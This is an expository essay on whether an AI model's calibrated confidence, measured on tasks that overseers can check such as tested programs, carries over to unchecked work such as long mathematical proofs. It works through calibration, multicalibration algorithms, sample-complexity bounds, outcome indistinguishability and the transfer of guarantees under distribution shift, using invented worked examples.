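# Whether Calibrated Confidence on Checkable Tasks Can Be Trusted on Tasks Overseers Cannot Check

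## Calibrated confidence and tasks that cannot be checked

Suppose a laboratory uses an AI language model to write short programs, which the staff can test, and fifty-page research arguments. The model gives a probability that each program or argument is right. The staff find that about nine in ten of the programs marked 90% work, so they have some reason to trust the model's probabilities for programs. But nobody there has the time or skill to check the arguments line by line, so the staff don't know whether about nine in ten of the arguments marked 90% are right too.

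The question, then, is whether a match between stated confidence and accuracy, once people have established it on tasks they can check, still holds on tasks they cannot. The person who has to rely on the answers is the overseer. (A weaker AI system that people already trust can play the same part.)

The model in this example is imaginary, but the split between the two kinds of work is real. In October 2026 the AI company OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts produced by an internal model. Its announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, says that many of the proofs, though not all, come with a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check a proof. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, reports that around 45% of the papers have some Lean code. The rest need human readers. Within a day OpenAI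 had withdrawn three of the papers, none of which had Lean code. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated the argument in one paper and a construction that the other two depended on.

### What calibration means

Confidence is calibrated when, among the answers that carry confidence v, a fraction v are right. The standard illustration is weather. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, a survey of the theory, put it this way: on the days when a calibrated forecaster gives a 60% chance of rain, it rains 60% of the time. In symbols, let x be a task together with the model's answer, let y be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let f(x) be the stated confidence. Calibration requires

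$$P(y=1 \mid f(x)=v)=v$$

for every value v that the model uses. It makes no difference where f comes from. An overseer can simply ask for a number in the prompt, as ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, do, or compute one from the probabilities the model gave to the words of its answer.

Calibration is easy to confuse with two other virtues, and a table of counts shows the differences. This example uses invented figures for 400 programs, 260 of them correct, and compares three ways the model might have stated its confidence in them.

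| Way of stating confidence | Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Fraction right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graded | 90% | 200 | 180 | 90% |
| Graded | 60% | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| Graded | 20% | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| Constant | 65% | 400 | 260 | 65% |
| Timid | 60% | 260 | 260 | 100% |
| Timid | 50% | 140 | 0 | 0% |

The accuracy is 65% throughout, because the programs are the same. Graded and Constant are both calibrated, but Constant gives every program the average accuracy as its confidence, so its scores cannot be used to tell a good program from a bad one. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (Simeone, 2026), a set of lecture notes, uses the same device to show that calibration differs from being informative. Timid separates right programs from wrong ones perfectly, giving every right one 60% and every wrong one 50%, but it is badly calibrated. The usual measure of miscalibration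 is the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy over groups, or bins, of answers with similar confidence. It is zero for Graded and Constant, and 0.65 × 40 + 0.35 × 50 = 43.5 percentage points for Timid.

An identity in *Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers* (2023) shows how these qualities combine. The average squared distance between confidence and outcome splits into three terms:

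$$\mathbb{E}[(y-f)^2]=\mathrm{Var}(y)-\mathrm{Var}(\mathbb{E}[y\mid f])+\mathbb{E}[(f-\mathbb{E}[y\mid f])^2]$$

The first term depends only on how often the answers are right, and here it is 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.2275. The second, called sharpness, measures how well the confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The third is miscalibration. Graded's total is 0.2275 − 0.0825 + 0 = 0.145. Constant has no sharpness, and its total stays at 0.2275. Timid has the maximum possible sharpness, but miscalibration cancels most of the benefit, and its total is 0.1915.

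Timid is also easy to repair. Anyone who has the counts can read its 60% as 100% and its 50% as 0%, which makes its confidence both calibrated and perfectly informative. Constant cannot be repaired this way. Calibrating or recalibrating a model means adjusting its stated confidence like this to fit its observed accuracy. But the adjustment requires the "Right" column, which is blank for the research arguments.

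A model cannot supply the ground truth that calibration requires. *Position* (2026) argues for training language models to be consistent with themselves, but makes an exception for calibration because whether an answer is correct has to come from an external source. In *When Models Know When They Do Not Know*, Hao, Lu and colleagues (2026) define calibration relative to a verifier, a procedure that takes a task and an answer and returns a score. For code, the verifier runs the program and compares the output with the expected one. (Verifiers can also be wrong, which is a separate difficulty.) *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) likewise defines correctness only for tasks with an automatic checker or some other oracle, and warns that a calibrated probability of being correct may not be available for open-ended work.

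### Why some tasks escape checking

A task is checkable here if the overseer can find out with acceptable effort whether an answer is right, and uncheckable if the overseer can't find this out by the time the answer has to be used. Whether a task is checkable can therefore depend on the overseer and change over time. Three quite different obstacles can make a task uncheckable.

The most mundane reason is that the check takes too many resources or comes too late. This happens even with formal proofs. When the AI company Anthropic produced a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines long, the Xena post reports that its author ran out of memory trying to compile the proof and could not vouch for it until Anthropic lent a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Somebody also has to confirm that the theorem in the code is the theorem in the paper, and in around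 38 of the OpenAI releases the Lean code does not even state the paper's main result. On lateness, *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) considers AI agents that help to judge whether the next, more capable AI is safe to deploy. Most sciences correct their mistakes by trying things and seeing what happens, but here an over-optimistic judgement could lead people to deploy a dangerous system before anyone caught the error.

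Checking an answer can also require expertise the checker lacks. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, use the example of people without medical training who try to get sound medical advice from a model that has absorbed both the research literature and a great deal of nonsense. Unlike a clinician, they can't tell the two apart. Research mathematics has the same problem at a more advanced level. In February 2026 OpenAI published its model's attempts at ten research-level problems from the First Proof challenge. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI concedes that the correctness of such attempts is hard to establish without expert review. The company at first thought its answer to the second problem was probably correct, but changed its mind after reading the organisers' commentary and other people's analysis.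 Bowkis and colleagues expect that some arguments will eventually rest on concepts no human can follow, which would leave no expert able to review them.

The third obstacle is that there may be no agreed standard of correctness. Readers often differ on whether one sentence implies another, and no further investigation would show that one side was mistaken. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Tao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) adds the example of skin lesions that dermatologists legitimately classify in different ways. That example is less clear-cut, since a biopsy would settle many of the cases.

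Calibration is hard to define without a standard for correct answers, because "a fraction v are right" presupposes a fact about which ones are right. The common workaround is to treat the majority vote as the truth. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, show why this goes wrong. If 70% of readers say, for each of a hundred sentence pairs, that the first sentence implies the second, then a model that answers "implies" with 70% confidence matches the readers exactly. Scored against the majority vote, however, it is right every time, so its confidence is 30 points too low and it counts as miscalibrated. It would have to report 100% confidence to look calibrated, even though the readers are divided. Baan and colleagues would instead compare the model's probabilities with the spread of human judgements, case by case. Tao and colleagues still average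 over cases but score each answer against the label of a randomly drawn expert. Both proposals are sensible, but they make confidence mean the chance that a person would agree, which does not help an overseer who worries that people are wrong.

Disagreement alone does not put a task in this third class. Google DeepMind also attempted the First Proof problems, and Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* mentions that experts do not all agree about one of its proofs. The proof is still either valid or not. Likewise, an AI system either is or is not secretly pursuing a goal of its own, however much specialists argue about it. For tasks like these, "90% likely to be right" has a clear meaning, and the only problem is that nobody can count how many of the answers are right. The mathematics of calibration mostly assumes such tasks, where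 y is 0 or 1 whether or not anyone can see it.

### How checked and unchecked tasks can differ

Let the source, P, be the distribution of tasks that the overseer has checked, and the target, Q, the distribution on which the confidence will be used. The overseer has tasks, answers and stated confidences from both, but outcomes only from the source. The opening question can now be stated exactly: if P(y=1 | f(x)=v) = v for every v, when is Q(y=1 | f(x)=v) also equal or close to v?

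The question is easy to answer if Q is the same as P, and Hao and colleagues limit their claim to new data from the same distribution. The interesting cases are those where Q and P differ.

Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes while the chance of being right on any given input stays the same. Suppose that 80% of the checked programs are short, and that the model gets 95% of the short ones and 60% of the long ones right. If it reports 88% confidence on every program, it is calibrated overall. If the laboratory then starts asking for long programs 80% of the time, accuracy falls to 67% while the stated confidence stays at 88%, although the model is as good at each program as before. Had the model reported 95% for short programs and 60% for long ones, it would have stayed calibrated. This is the simplest reason to want calibration within groups of tasks as well as overall, which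 multicalibration requires for many overlapping groups at once.

Concept shift is harder to detect than covariate shift because the chance of being right changes even for inputs whose observed features are the same. Suppose the overseer records the field, length and stated confidence of each mathematical argument. The checked arguments solve textbook exercises, whose solutions the model may well have seen during training, while the unchecked ones address open problems. Two ten-page arguments in algebra, both marked 90%, look identical in the records, but the one about the open problem is much more likely to be wrong. The overseer can detect a covariate shift by comparing the checked inputs with the unchecked ones, but to detect this kind of concept shift, they would need to know whether the unchecked arguments were right.

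Overlap is the condition that every kind of task in the target also occurs in the source. It fails if, for example, the longest argument anyone has checked is twenty pages and the target contains arguments of two hundred pages. Reweighting the checked cases cannot fix this, because none of them are that long.

Whether an overseer faces concept shift or a lack of overlap depends partly on how finely the records describe a task. If they include only length and stated confidence, programs and proofs may seem to overlap, and the real difference between them appears as concept shift, with the same length and confidence corresponding to different accuracy. If the records also include subject matter, the concept shift may shrink, but programs and proofs no longer overlap. The step from tested programs to fifty-page research arguments is so large that avoiding both problems would be surprising.

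### What an overseer would do with a trustworthy probability

Scalable oversight means supervising AI systems on work that people cannot judge directly. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, defines the problem as correctly rewarding the behaviour people want even when they cannot judge it efficiently. Bowman and colleagues add that the supervision should stay reliable after models reach broadly human-level performance. One family of methods breaks a hard question into pieces small enough for a person to check. Bowkis and colleagues contrast this with generalisation, where developers train a model on tasks they can supervise and hope that its performance carries over to other tasks. Applying confidence calibrated on checkable tasks to other tasks also depends on generalisation, but assumes less than usual. The model does not have to be as accurate on the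 hard tasks as on the easy ones, but its stated confidence has to fall when its accuracy does.

If calibration carries over to tasks the overseer cannot check, the overseer can use the model's confidence to decide when to request an expert review. Gopalan and Hu illustrate this kind of decision with a forecast of rain. If carrying an umbrella on a dry day is assigned a loss of 0.1 and getting wet a loss of 0.9, the rule is to carry one whenever the chance of rain is at least 10%. When the forecast is calibrated and there is nothing else to go on, that rule is the best available. The same reasoning applies to reviews. If accepting a wrong argument is nine times as bad as wasting a review on a right one, the overseer should request a review whenever confidence is 90% or lower and accept the rest. The model can also decline to answer and hand the case to a person, which Simeone's notes treat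 as one more action with its own loss. Calibrated confidence also helps when a decision rests on many separate findings, as a judgement about the safety of a new AI system does, because whoever combines the findings needs to know how much weight to give each one.

Calibration holds only on average. In the table above, Graded gives 200 programs 90% confidence, and 20 of them are wrong, but the overseer cannot tell from the calibration which 20. The same program might get 90% from Graded and 65% from Constant, though both are calibrated, because each number is the share of correct answers among all those given that number. Gopalan and Hu warn that a predictor of disease may be calibrated over all patients and still be badly wrong for those with one uncommon medical history. Calibrating within that group would help its members, but the prediction would still be an average over them.

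How much this matters depends on how much harm a mistake can do. A firm that accepts a thousand small programs at 99% confidence can tolerate about ten failures. The AISI agenda focuses on settings where a single error could cause large-scale harm, and it notes that some proposed oversight methods would at best ensure honesty in all but a small fraction of cases. An overseer who accepts a thousand research arguments at 99% confidence should also expect about ten bad ones, and the confidence is equally well calibrated whether those ten concern minor lemmas or the decision to deploy.

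## What multicalibration guarantees on labelled data

A model can be calibrated over all tasks taken together but miscalibrated on groups of them, because errors in different groups can cancel. Suppose the laboratory tests 400 programs that the model marked 70% and finds that 280 work, so the model is perfectly calibrated on the full set. Suppose also that 90 of the 100 short Python programs work, 70 of the 100 long Python programs, 70 of the 100 short programs in other languages, and 50 of the 100 long ones. The stated confidence is then ten points too low for Python and ten points too high for other languages.

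*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) uses a hospital's risk score to explain why recalibrating each group separately fails once the groups overlap or become too numerous to list. With code, for example, long Python programs belong both to the Python group, where confidence should go up, and to the group of long programs, where it should go down.

Multicalibration requires predictions to be calibrated within every one of a large collection of groups, which may overlap. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced it as a protection against discrimination. They worried about a lender whose model gives every member of a poor community the community's average chance of repaying a loan. Those predictions are calibrated for the community as a whole, but a lender relying on them would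 reject members who would have repaid.

### The definition

Let p\*(x) be the true probability that the answer in x is right, given all the information available about x. Let S be a group of tasks, and let S_v be the members of S to which the model gives confidence v. The confidence f is α-calibrated on S if there is a part S′ of S, containing at least a fraction 1 − α of it, such that for every v

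$$\Bigl|\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim S_v\cap S'}\bigl[f(x)-p^*(x)\bigr]\Bigr|\le\alpha$$

The tolerance is α, so α = 0.05 allows a gap of five percentage points. The definition leaves out a small part of the group because some confidence levels may occur too rarely in it for a sample of reasonable size to show whether they are accurate. The confidence is α-multicalibrated on a group class C if it is α-calibrated on every group in C.

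Multiaccuracy is a weaker condition, which requires average confidence to match average accuracy in each group but not at each confidence level within the group. Suppose the model gave 40% to the long programs above that were in other languages, and 80% to all the rest. Its average confidence would match its accuracy for all programs (70%), for Python programs (80%) and for long programs (60%), so it would be multiaccurate on these three groups. But it would not be multicalibrated, because half of the programs marked 40% work. An overseer who acts on individual confidence values, for example by sending everything below 45% to a reviewer, needs multicalibration.

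The strength of the guarantee depends on which groups C contains, and C can't contain every group. Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) point out in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* that the tasks a model gets wrong themselves form a group on which it is miscalibrated, so only a perfect predictor would be calibrated on every group. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with an auditor who, once the outcomes are known, finds a group that did better than predicted. Whoever built the predictor may have neglected that group, or its members may just have been lucky.

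Multicalibration covers groups that could have been identified efficiently beforehand. A group is efficiently identifiable if a small circuit, meaning a network of few elementary logic gates, can compute from the data on a task whether the task belongs to the group. The group "written in Python and longer than 200 lines" needs only a tiny circuit, but "contains a bug" may need an enormous one, because deciding membership amounts to checking the program. A group picked at random also needs a large circuit, since in general the only way to describe it is to list its members. The class of groups C typically consists of all combinations of up to four attributes, or all small decision trees, and includes mostly groups that nobody would have thought to name.

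### Audit, correct, repeat

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also give an algorithm that achieves multicalibration. It can start from any confidence values (they use 50% for every task), and it divides the confidence scale into narrow bins. For each group in C and each bin, it compares average confidence with observed accuracy, skipping combinations with too few members. If it finds a gap larger than the tolerance, it shifts the confidence of those tasks by the size of the gap. It then restarts the comparisons, because the shift may have created new gaps elsewhere. It stops when it finds no gap larger than the tolerance.

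For the 400 programs, we treat the counts as the true probabilities. C consists of three groups: all programs, Python programs and long programs. The tolerance is five points.

| Programs (100 of each) | Right | At the start | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, Python | 90% | 70% | 80% | 80% |
| Long, Python | 70% | 70% | 80% | 80% |
| Short, other languages | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
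| Long, other languages | 50% | 70% | 70% | 50% |

In the first round, the Python programs have an accuracy of 80% against a confidence of 70%, so their confidence goes up by ten points. This makes the long Python programs overconfident, because 70% was exactly right for them. In the second round, the largest gap is among long programs marked 70%. These are now only the long programs in other languages, and half of them work, so their confidence falls by 20 points. "Long programs in other languages" is not one of the three groups in C, but it could be corrected separately because the first round gave the Python programs a different confidence level. In the third round, long programs marked 80% go down to 70%. In the fourth and last, the short Python programs, now the only ones at 80%, go up to 90%.

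The process has to end, even though one correction can undo part of another. The total squared distance from the truth is the sum of (p\*(x) − f(x))² over all tasks. If n tasks have an average gap of δ, shifting f by δ on all of them reduces this sum by nδ². In the example, the sum starts at 8, falls by 200 × 0.1² = 2 in the first round and by 100 × 0.2² = 4 in the second, and reaches zero after the fourth. The overseer doesn't need to know the sum, because with N total tasks it can't start above N or fall below zero. If every correction removes at least some fixed amount, the number of corrections is therefore limited.

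That amount depends on γ, the share of all tasks in the smallest group, and λ, the width of a bin. The algorithm corrects a set only if it has at least αλγN members and a gap of at least about α/2. Each correction therefore removes at least α³λγN/16, even with some error in the estimated accuracies. So there are at most 16/(α³λγ) corrections, or on the order of 1/(α⁴γ) if the bins are as wide as the tolerance.

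### What it takes to get there

This count also limits how complicated the finished predictor can be. Each correction adds one copy of the circuit that tests membership of a group, plus a little arithmetic. If every group in C has a circuit of size at most s, the whole predictor has size O(s/α⁴γ). This bound doesn't depend on the number of groups or the complexity of p\*. The validity of a mathematical argument may depend on facts that nobody can compute, but a fairly simple predictor will still be multicalibrated on the arguments in the labelled population, because it predicts averages wherever the groups in C provide no further information.

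The labelled data needed are a greater obstacle. Once an overseer has used a sample to choose a correction, the same sample makes the result look better than it is. The simplest solution is to label a fresh sample for every correction. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues bound the total at log|C|/α⁶γ⁶, where |C| is the number of groups, α is the tolerance and γ is the smallest group's share of the data. Squaring the number of groups only doubles the requirement, but tightening the tolerance or including smaller groups raises it steeply. With a thousand groups, a tolerance of 0.1 and a smallest group of 10%, the formula gives about seven trillion labelled tasks, ignoring constants. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also show that adding noise to the estimates, a technique from differential privacy that limits the influence of any single example, allows data to be reused. This reduces the bound to log|C|/α^(11/2)γ^(3/2),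 or about 70 million tasks in the same example.

These are worst-case figures, and later work has improved them a great deal. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) measures the error ε as the ECE within the worst group, with each group weighted by its size. By that measure, multicalibration requires about ε⁻³ labelled examples, and that many are sufficient, up to logarithmic factors. The 2017 algorithm needs about ε⁻⁷. Plain calibration needs only ε⁻², since estimating the average accuracy is enough. For an error of one percentage point, the formulas give a million examples for multicalibration, a hundred trillion for the 2017 algorithm and ten thousand for plain calibration. The gap between ε⁻³ and ε⁻² arises only when the number of groups grows as ε shrinks. With a small fixed number of groups, as in the example, an overseer can split the tasks by every combination of group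 memberships and use the average accuracy in each.

The third difficulty is computing time. The algorithm inspects every group in C, which is infeasible for a class like all small decision trees, so a practical version has to find a group with a gap without trying them all. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that this is essentially as hard as weak agnostic learning on C. A weak agnostic learner receives examples with numerical labels. If some rule in C has more than a certain correlation with the labels, the learner has to return a rule, not necessarily from C, that also correlates with them, though perhaps less strongly. To use such a learner for an audit, the overseer picks a confidence level, labels each task at that level with half the difference between confidence and outcome, and labels all other tasks zero. If a group has a gap, membership in it correlates with these labels, and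 the learner returns a rule that can be used to correct the confidences. Conversely, any fast method of multicalibrating on C yields a fast weak agnostic learner for C. Agnostic learning is known to be hard in theory, so there is probably no fast method that works in general, although Hansen and colleagues note that ordinary machine learning usually does well enough in practice.

Making a predictor multicalibrated should not make it much less accurate. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show that an overseer can make any existing predictor multicalibrated while increasing its average squared distance from p\* by less than 6α, provided the predictor's own confidence levels are added to the list of groups. If the corrections then change the predictor a lot, they must make it more accurate.

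### Probabilities that no test in the class can refute

Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, offer another way to understand what the overseer has gained. Imagine replacing the real outcomes with simulated ones: for each task, a biased coin comes up "right" with probability f(x). Write ỹ for the simulated outcome and y for the real one. A test A looks at a task, its outcome and its stated confidence, and returns 1 or 0. The confidence is outcome indistinguishable for a class of tests if, for every test A in the class,

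$$\Bigl|\Pr[A(x,y,f(x))=1]-\Pr[A(x,\tilde y,f(x))=1]\Bigr|\le\varepsilon$$

One test returns 1 when a program is in Python, carries 70% confidence and works. On the original 400 programs it returns 1 for 160, or 40%. With simulated outcomes it would return 1 for about 140, or 35%. This five-point difference shows that the model's probabilities are wrong. It equals the ten-point gap for Python programs multiplied by their share of all the programs, which is one half. Every group with a gap has a corresponding test that exposes it. Dwork and colleagues prove that, with slightly different tolerances in each direction, multicalibration is equivalent to passing all the tests in a related class, and multiaccuracy to passing the tests that use the task and the outcome but not the confidence.

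Dwork and colleagues also consider more intrusive tests, which can query the predictor for its confidence on other tasks or read its code. Passing these tests can take far more computation. If BPP ≠ PSPACE, a standard conjecture in complexity theory, then no fast predictor can pass every test in certain collections of fast tests that query the predictor, at least to the required precision. They conclude that auditors of risk scores used in courts should be allowed to query the algorithm, since a record of its past predictions supports only weaker tests.

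A probability can pass every available test and still be far from the truth. Suppose half of a set of mathematical arguments are valid, and the available tests cannot distinguish them from the invalid ones. Assigning 50% confidence to every argument then passes every test, although the true probability is 0 or 1 each time. Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that one can learn an incorrect model in this way without any efficient inspection detecting it. For an overseer, the 50% is a fair summary of what the tests can reveal, but a better mathematician or a larger class of tests might separate the valid arguments from the invalid ones.

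Multicalibration doesn't guarantee informative confidence either. If C contains only the set of all tasks, a constant predictor that always gives the overall success rate passes, just as it does for plain calibration. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) quantifies the loss using simulated cases whose exact probabilities are known. Such a predictor's distance from the true probabilities equals all the information that the input carries about the outcome. Adding groups to C forces the confidence to vary, but only as far as those groups differ in accuracy. In the example, suppose the 30 failures among the 100 short programs in other languages all involve dates. With no group for date handling, the predictor still gives each of the 100 programs 70%.

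Very small groups have little protection even when C includes them. The 2017 bounds grow without limit as γ shrinks, so an overseer has to choose a minimum group size in advance. The newer bounds have no minimum, but they multiply each gap by the group's share of all tasks. With ε = 0.01, the confidence could be 50 points off throughout a group that makes up 1% of the tasks, because this adds only 0.005 to the error. All of these results apply to the distribution from which the overseer drew the labelled tasks, and extending them to a different distribution requires a further argument.

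### When the extra step helped

In 2024 Hansen and colleagues published the first broad comparison of multicalibration with simpler methods. They ran multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times on classifiers for nine datasets: five tables of records such as incomes and loans, two collections of text and two of images. Each dataset had 10 to 20 groups, none smaller than 0.5% of the data. They mainly measured the highest calibration error in any group, using a smoothed version of the ECE.

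On tabular data, models that were already well calibrated gained little. For a small neural network on a survey of medical spending, the worst group's error was 8.6 points before correction, 10.4 after the 2017 algorithm and 7.6 after a newer one. These differences were within the noise. Badly calibrated models improved much more. For naive Bayes, a simple classifier that tends to produce extreme probabilities, the worst group's error fell from 28.7 points to 10.4. But isotonic regression, a standard method that ignores groups and fits a single rising curve from confidence to accuracy, also lowered that error, to 12.2.

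Image and text models had more room for improvement, and the 2017 algorithm reduced the worst group's error in five of six cases. That error fell from 7 points to 2 for an image model for tissue slides and from 9 to about 5 for a model for product reviews. For a small language model fine-tuned to classify online comments, it fell from 6 points to 4.3, although isotonic regression reduced it further, to 3.2.

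The experiments also show how much the theoretical guarantee about accuracy depends on having enough data. On the medical survey, the best version of the 2017 algorithm ended with an accuracy of 83.5% whichever model it started from, so the corrections must have replaced most of the original predictor. The neural network alone reached 86.4%. Labelled examples reserved for multicalibration cannot be used for training, and on a set of mortgage applications the split that was best for the worst group lowered accuracy by about two points. The algorithms were also very sensitive to their settings. Hansen and colleagues recommend trying isotonic regression first and checking whether the worst group is then good enough.

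Experience at Meta is more favourable. *MCGrad* (2025) describes an algorithm that the company has used on hundreds of models, which together make more than a million predictions a second. In live comparisons, the algorithm beat Platt scaling, another standard method that fits one curve for all groups, on 24 of 27 models. Predictions on that scale presumably give Meta a steady supply of outcomes, which a laboratory that pays experts to check each answer would not have.

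### Measuring whether it worked

The calibration error of the worst group, the natural measure of success, is unreliable in small samples. If ten programs each have exactly a 70% chance of working, the fraction that work has a standard deviation of about 14 points. Among a thousand groups, some of them this small, the worst will appear badly calibrated by chance. Guy, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) found this in *Measuring multi-calibration*, using census data on 134,094 Californian households to predict which ones owned a tablet computer. Isotonic regression lowered both the prediction error and the overall calibration error, but the unweighted worst-group error rose from 0.41 to 0.53. When they divided each group's error by the noise expected in a group of that size and rescaled the result, the measure instead fell from 0.057 to 0.017.

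The correction gives small groups less influence by weighting each group's gap roughly in proportion to the square root of the group's size. A gap in a group with 1% of the data therefore counts about a tenth as much as the same gap in the whole population. This is sensible when most apparent gaps in small groups are noise, but a large, real gap in a small group can go unreported until the gaps that count for more are fixed.

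Because of noise, an overseer should also not expect a multicalibration error of zero. Dai and colleagues used sampled outcomes to measure the error of the true probabilities in their simulated cases, and even these scored above zero. A more useful baseline is the score a perfectly calibrated predictor would get on the same number of examples.

Checking multicalibration can also be computationally hard when the group class is rich, even with plentiful data. Okoroafor considers a regulator or user who wants to check a predictor that somebody else trained. For some classes, estimating the predictor's multicalibration error accurately is NP-hard, even though finding the best-fitting group for any given set of labels is fast. A rough estimate is feasible but may be off by a factor of √m, where m is the number of confidence levels, or a factor of ten for confidence in whole percentages. Learning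 a new multicalibrated predictor for the same class is also feasible, so an overseer who is told that a model's confidence is multicalibrated may find it easier to redo the calibration than to verify the claim.

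## When the guarantee carries over to unlabelled tasks

If confidence is calibrated separately for short and long tasks, it stays calibrated when the mix of lengths changes, provided accuracy at each length stays the same, as the covariate-shift example in the first section showed. Suppose 80% of the checked tasks are short and 20% are long, and the model gets 90% of the short ones and 50% of the long ones right. A constant confidence of 82% is then calibrated on the checked tasks. If 20% of the unchecked tasks are short and 80% are long, the same accuracies give 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.58, so a constant 82% is 24 points too high. Confidence of 90% on short tasks and 50% on long ones would average 58%, matching the model's accuracy.

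The weight of a task, w(x) = Q(x)/P(x), is how many times more common it is in the target Q than in the source P. Short tasks have a weight of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 here, and long tasks a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4. Multiplying the errors on the checked tasks by these weights gives the error on the unchecked ones. For the constant 82%, the sum is

$$0.8\times0.25\times(0.90-0.82)+0.2\times4\times(0.50-0.82)=0.016-0.256=-0.24$$

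An overseer who knows the weights can therefore work out the target error from checked tasks alone. The transfer theorem guarantees that this weighted error is small for every weighting in a family, so the overseer doesn't need to know which one will apply.

### The theorem and its proof

Kim, Kern and colleagues (2022), in *Universal adaptability*, proved the theorem for statisticians who have data from one population, such as the patients of one hospital, and want to estimate averages in others. They let the class C contain weighting functions as well as groups. (A group is the special case of a function that equals 1 for members and 0 for everyone else.) They then ask for confidence f that satisfies

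$$\bigl|\mathbb{E}_P[c(x)(y-f(x))]\bigr|\le\alpha\quad\text{for every } c \text{ in } C$$

The proof takes two steps. The first is the reweighting identity from the example, written for any number of kinds of task:

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[y-f(x)]=\sum_x Q(x)\,[p^*(x)-f(x)]=\sum_x P(x)\,w(x)\,[p^*(x)-f(x)]=\mathbb{E}_P[w(x)(y-f(x))]$$

The second step picks any function c from C and splits the weight into c and a remainder:

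$$\mathbb{E}_P[w(x)(y-f(x))]=\mathbb{E}_P[c(x)(y-f(x))]+\mathbb{E}_P[(w(x)-c(x))(y-f(x))]$$

The first term on the right is at most α in size, by the condition on f. The second is at most the average distance between w and c, because y and f(x) both lie between 0 and 1 and so never differ by more than 1. Choosing the c that lies closest to w gives

$$\bigl|\mathbb{E}_Q[y]-\mathbb{E}_Q[f(x)]\bigr|\le\alpha+\min_{c\in C}\mathbb{E}_P|w(x)-c(x)|$$

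The model's average confidence on the unchecked tasks differs from its accuracy on them by at most the tolerance plus the distance from the true weight to the nearest function in C.

Kim and colleagues state the result as a comparison with propensity weighting, the usual statistical method for this problem. An analyst mixes equal numbers of source and target inputs and trains a classifier to estimate e(x), the probability that an input x came from the source. The analyst then averages the source outcomes, giving each one the weight (1 − e(x))/e(x). For short tasks in the example, e(x) is 0.8, so the weight is 0.25, as before. Kim and colleagues call a predictor universally adaptable if its error on every target is at most slightly larger than the error of propensity weighting with the best weight from a chosen family. They prove that a predictor has this property if it meets the condition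 above for all the weights in the family.

Propensity weighting requires a new classifier for each target and access to the source outcomes each time. With a universally adaptable predictor, an overseer recalibrates once on checked tasks and then only has to average the model's confidence over each new batch.

The perfect predictor p\* would have no error on any target that meets the theorem's assumptions, as Kim and Kern point out in slides also titled *Universal Adaptability*. Since nobody can learn p\* in general, how much of that protection the overseer gets depends on the class C. If w is far from C, the theorem gives no useful bound, but that doesn't show that the confidence is wrong. For instance, if C contains only the constant function 1, the bound for the 82% model is 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.2, or 120 points, while the real error is 24 points.

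### What the proof needs

The identity in the first step depends on two assumptions. The same p\* must apply in the source and the target, which rules out concept shift. If p\* changes but the input mix does not, every weight equals 1 and, as *Available Guardrails* (2026) notes, the weights contain no corrective signal. The identity also needs overlap, because w(x) divides by P(x). Kern, Kim and Zhou (2024), in *Multi-Accurate CATE is Robust to Unknown Covariate Shifts*, require the ratio to be finite. Kim and Kern put it more bluntly, writing that neither multicalibration nor propensity weighting can "create information".

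Even where overlap holds, a shift can magnify the errors that the condition allows in rare groups. For example, if tasks are grouped as "short" or "long", the tolerance is α = 0.02, and a fifth of source tasks are long, the condition allows confidence to be off by 0.02/0.2, or 10 points, on long tasks and by 0.02/0.8, or 2.5 points, on short ones. If 80% of target tasks are long, the total error can reach 8.5 points.

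Ye and Li (2026) give the general rule in *Multicalibration Boosting*. For any non-negative function h in the calibrated class, the guarantee covers the shift that makes each task more common in proportion to h(x). The error after that shift is at most α divided by the average of h over the source. An overseer who expects to use the model mainly on long, difficult tasks should therefore spend much of the checking budget on the longest and most difficult tasks that people can still check.

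### Averages and individual confidence levels

The condition in the theorem is multiaccuracy, the weaker of the two properties described in the previous section. Kim and colleagues call it multicalibration in their main text and explain the difference in a footnote. Multiaccuracy is sufficient because the theorem only concerns average confidence over the whole target.

The following invented figures show how large the difference can be.

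| Tasks | Confidence | Right | Share of checked tasks | Share of unchecked tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 80% | 85% | 40% | 10% |
| Short | 60% | 55% | 40% | 10% |
| Long | 80% | 60% | 10% | 40% |
| Long | 60% | 80% | 10% | 40% |

On the checked tasks, this model's answers marked 80% are right 80% of the time, and those marked 60% are right 60% of the time. Its average confidence also equals its accuracy on both short and long tasks (70% in each case), so it is calibrated overall and multiaccurate on the two lengths. As the theorem predicts, average confidence matches accuracy on the unchecked tasks too, at 70%. But the unchecked answers marked 80% are right only 65% of the time, and those marked 60% are right 75% of the time, so the overseer would accept the less accurate answers and review the more accurate ones.

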